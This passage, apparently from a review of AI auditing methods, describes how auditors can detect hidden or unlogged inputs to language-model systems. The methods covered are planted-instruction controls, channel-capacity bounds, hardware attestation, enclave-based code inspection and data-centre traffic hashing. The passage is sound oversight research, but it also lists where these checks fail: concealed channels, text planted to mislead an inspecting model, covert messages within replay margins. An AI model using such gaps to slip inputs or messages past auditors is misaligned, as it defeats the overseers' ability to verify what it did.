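The planted dependency should be as weak as the weakest effect the auditor wants to rule out. A test that detects an instruction to answer in French may still miss a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of answers with cautionary notes. The auditor should also run the control on the audited system, because sensitivity varies. The smallest leak that Kim and colleagues could trace to the right layer differed at least a hundredfold between models. The control should be repeated, because one success doesn't show how reliable the test is. If the test detects the planted instruction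 in 20 runs out of 20, the auditor can be 95% confident that it detects such instructions at least 86% of the time.

A successful control covers only the conditions in which the auditor ran it. Kim and colleagues first used texts of 48 tokens. Some models process long texts in chunks, and a mistake in passing information between chunks can't show up in a text shorter than one chunk. With longer texts, two released models, Zamba2 (256-token chunks) and Nemotron-H (128-token chunks), leaked information from later words into earlier positions across chunk boundaries. The fault is in a version of the code that runs when certain optional fast components are missing. Kim and colleagues couldn't run the control on some of the other models, and they describe those clean results as provisional.

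Reading the source code revealed the mistake in Nemotron-H before the model was run. An auditor with access to a system's design can likewise find channels that no probe activated.

### Limits from the system's design

An unsigned web draft, which also reported the scratchpad experiments, proposes a way to calculate an upper limit on how much unrecorded information can enter a system. The auditor draws a diagram of all the channels that can carry information to the model and gives each unlogged channel a capacity in bits. For example, a channel for notes of up to 1,000 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 65,536, can carry at most 16,000 bits. The auditor then finds the minimum cut, which is the set of channels with the lowest total capacity that would, if blocked, separate the model from every unrecorded source. The total capacity of that set is the upper limit.

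The draft applies this to an agent that chooses between tools. When the log includes only the outputs, the limit is 16,464 bits, of which 16,384 come from the agent's scratchpad and 80 from its routing data. Logging the routing data lowers the limit to 16,384 bits, and logging the scratchpad as well lowers it to 0.

A limit of zero bits covers rare and inactive inputs, which probes can easily miss. Any limit above zero is much less useful, because the number of bits does not predict the size of their effect. One bit is enough to switch an instruction on or off, while the scratchpad's 16,384 bits had only a tiny measured effect on the agent's choices. The calculation may also miss an instruction that never changes, because a constant carries no information, so the auditor has to list fixed texts separately.

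The bound is valid only if the diagram includes every channel. If the provider forgets or conceals one, a calculated bound of zero is wrong, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake. The auditor also has to trust that no channel exceeds its stated capacity. The bound is therefore most useful for deciding what to log and where to plant a control or aim the next probes.

### Hardware that vouches for the software

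Attestation can supply evidence about what ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a system for a public agency that scores grant applications with a language model and wants to keep its scoring rules secret. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the processor isolates so that even the operator can't read or change what happens there.

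The record of an evaluation comes about in four steps:

1. At launch, the processor calculates a hash of the software, the model's weights, the scoring rules and the prompt template, and signs it.
2. An outside verifier compares this hash with a list of approved versions that the agency published beforehand.
3. For each application, the software hashes the original file, the cleaned-up text, the full input to the model and the output.
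4. The isolated environment signs all of these together with a timestamp, and the record goes into a log that nobody can change unnoticed.

If someone replaces the approved prompt template, the launch hash no longer matches, whether the new template affects one application or all of them. The check therefore detects the replacement even if its effect is rare or constant, and it needs no probes or reference distribution.

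The launch hash identifies only the software that started. Approved software might still fetch a stored memory or keep something from the previous application. The hash of the model's full input can reveal added text, but only to someone who can reconstruct the expected input. Because the scoring rules are secret, a trusted third party has to do this. Anything that reaches the model outside that input, such as a change to its internal activity, would not alter the hash.

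The auditor also has to trust the chip maker's signing keys, the processor's firmware, the service that checks the signatures and whoever maintains the approved list. Bicakci recommends having an independent body maintain the list, because an agency that maintains its own list has a conflict of interest. The paper presents a design but doesn't measure how much the design would slow the model down.

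Someone must also establish that the approved software has no unlogged channels, and the provider may not want to publish the code. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype for this kind of problem. A language model in a trusted execution environment reads the private code and answers an outsider's questions with true, false, unsure or error. With a limit of about 40 questions, the answers can reveal at most 80 bits of information about the code.

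Rowstron tested the prototype on the code of 21 published computer science papers, asking questions such as whether the code implemented the system in the paper. In control tests, the model received the wrong code, and it distinguished this from the right code. An auditor could use the method to ask whether the software ever adds text to a prompt without logging it, but nobody has tested the method on that question.

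The answer's accuracy depends on how well the model reads the code, and the provider could plant text in the files to mislead the model. The design can't prevent that, but it preserves a signed record of every file the model read, which could later serve as evidence. In the prototype, the more capable models ran at outside companies, which therefore saw parts of the private code. The auditor also needs attestation to confirm that the inspected code is the code in use.

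### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Audits of ordinary traffic need a complete record of that traffic. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose making this record at the data centre's boundary. Their proposal is intended for international AI agreements, under which one country might want to check that another isn't running undeclared work on its chips.

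Devices on every cable between the computers and the outside world hash all the data that passes through. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator stores the data. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the operator must hand over the matching data to a secure facility, which replays the computation. If the operator misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random picks have a 96% chance of including at least one misreported record.

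The two sides don't need to trust the same processor. Simple optical splitters copy the light in the cables, so each side can check what the other side's devices calculate and send. The device also rewrites parts of the data packets that could carry secret messages, using random numbers that both sides contribute to.

Taps at the data centre's boundary give the inspector a record of what crossed it, but not of everything that influenced an answer. A system prompt or a user's stored memories may already be inside when a call arrives, so the taps would not register them again. Only a replay from the declared inputs could reveal their effect.

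Even that replay is inexact, because rounding differs between computers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Rinberg and colleagues' results that replay leaves about 0.1 bits per token unexplained, or about 50 bits in a 500-token answer. A hidden input that only changed the choice between almost equally likely words could stay within that margin. They suggest logging details such as the batch, software version and seed, and replaying on identical hardware, which could bring the margin close to zero.

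The inspector must also trust that the facility has no other connection to the outside, such as an extra cable or a radio link, and checking this requires physical monitoring. Messages hidden in ordinary user requests can still enter, since Cankaya and colleagues put no limit on secret communication into the data centre. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but no experiment has yet tested the complete design.
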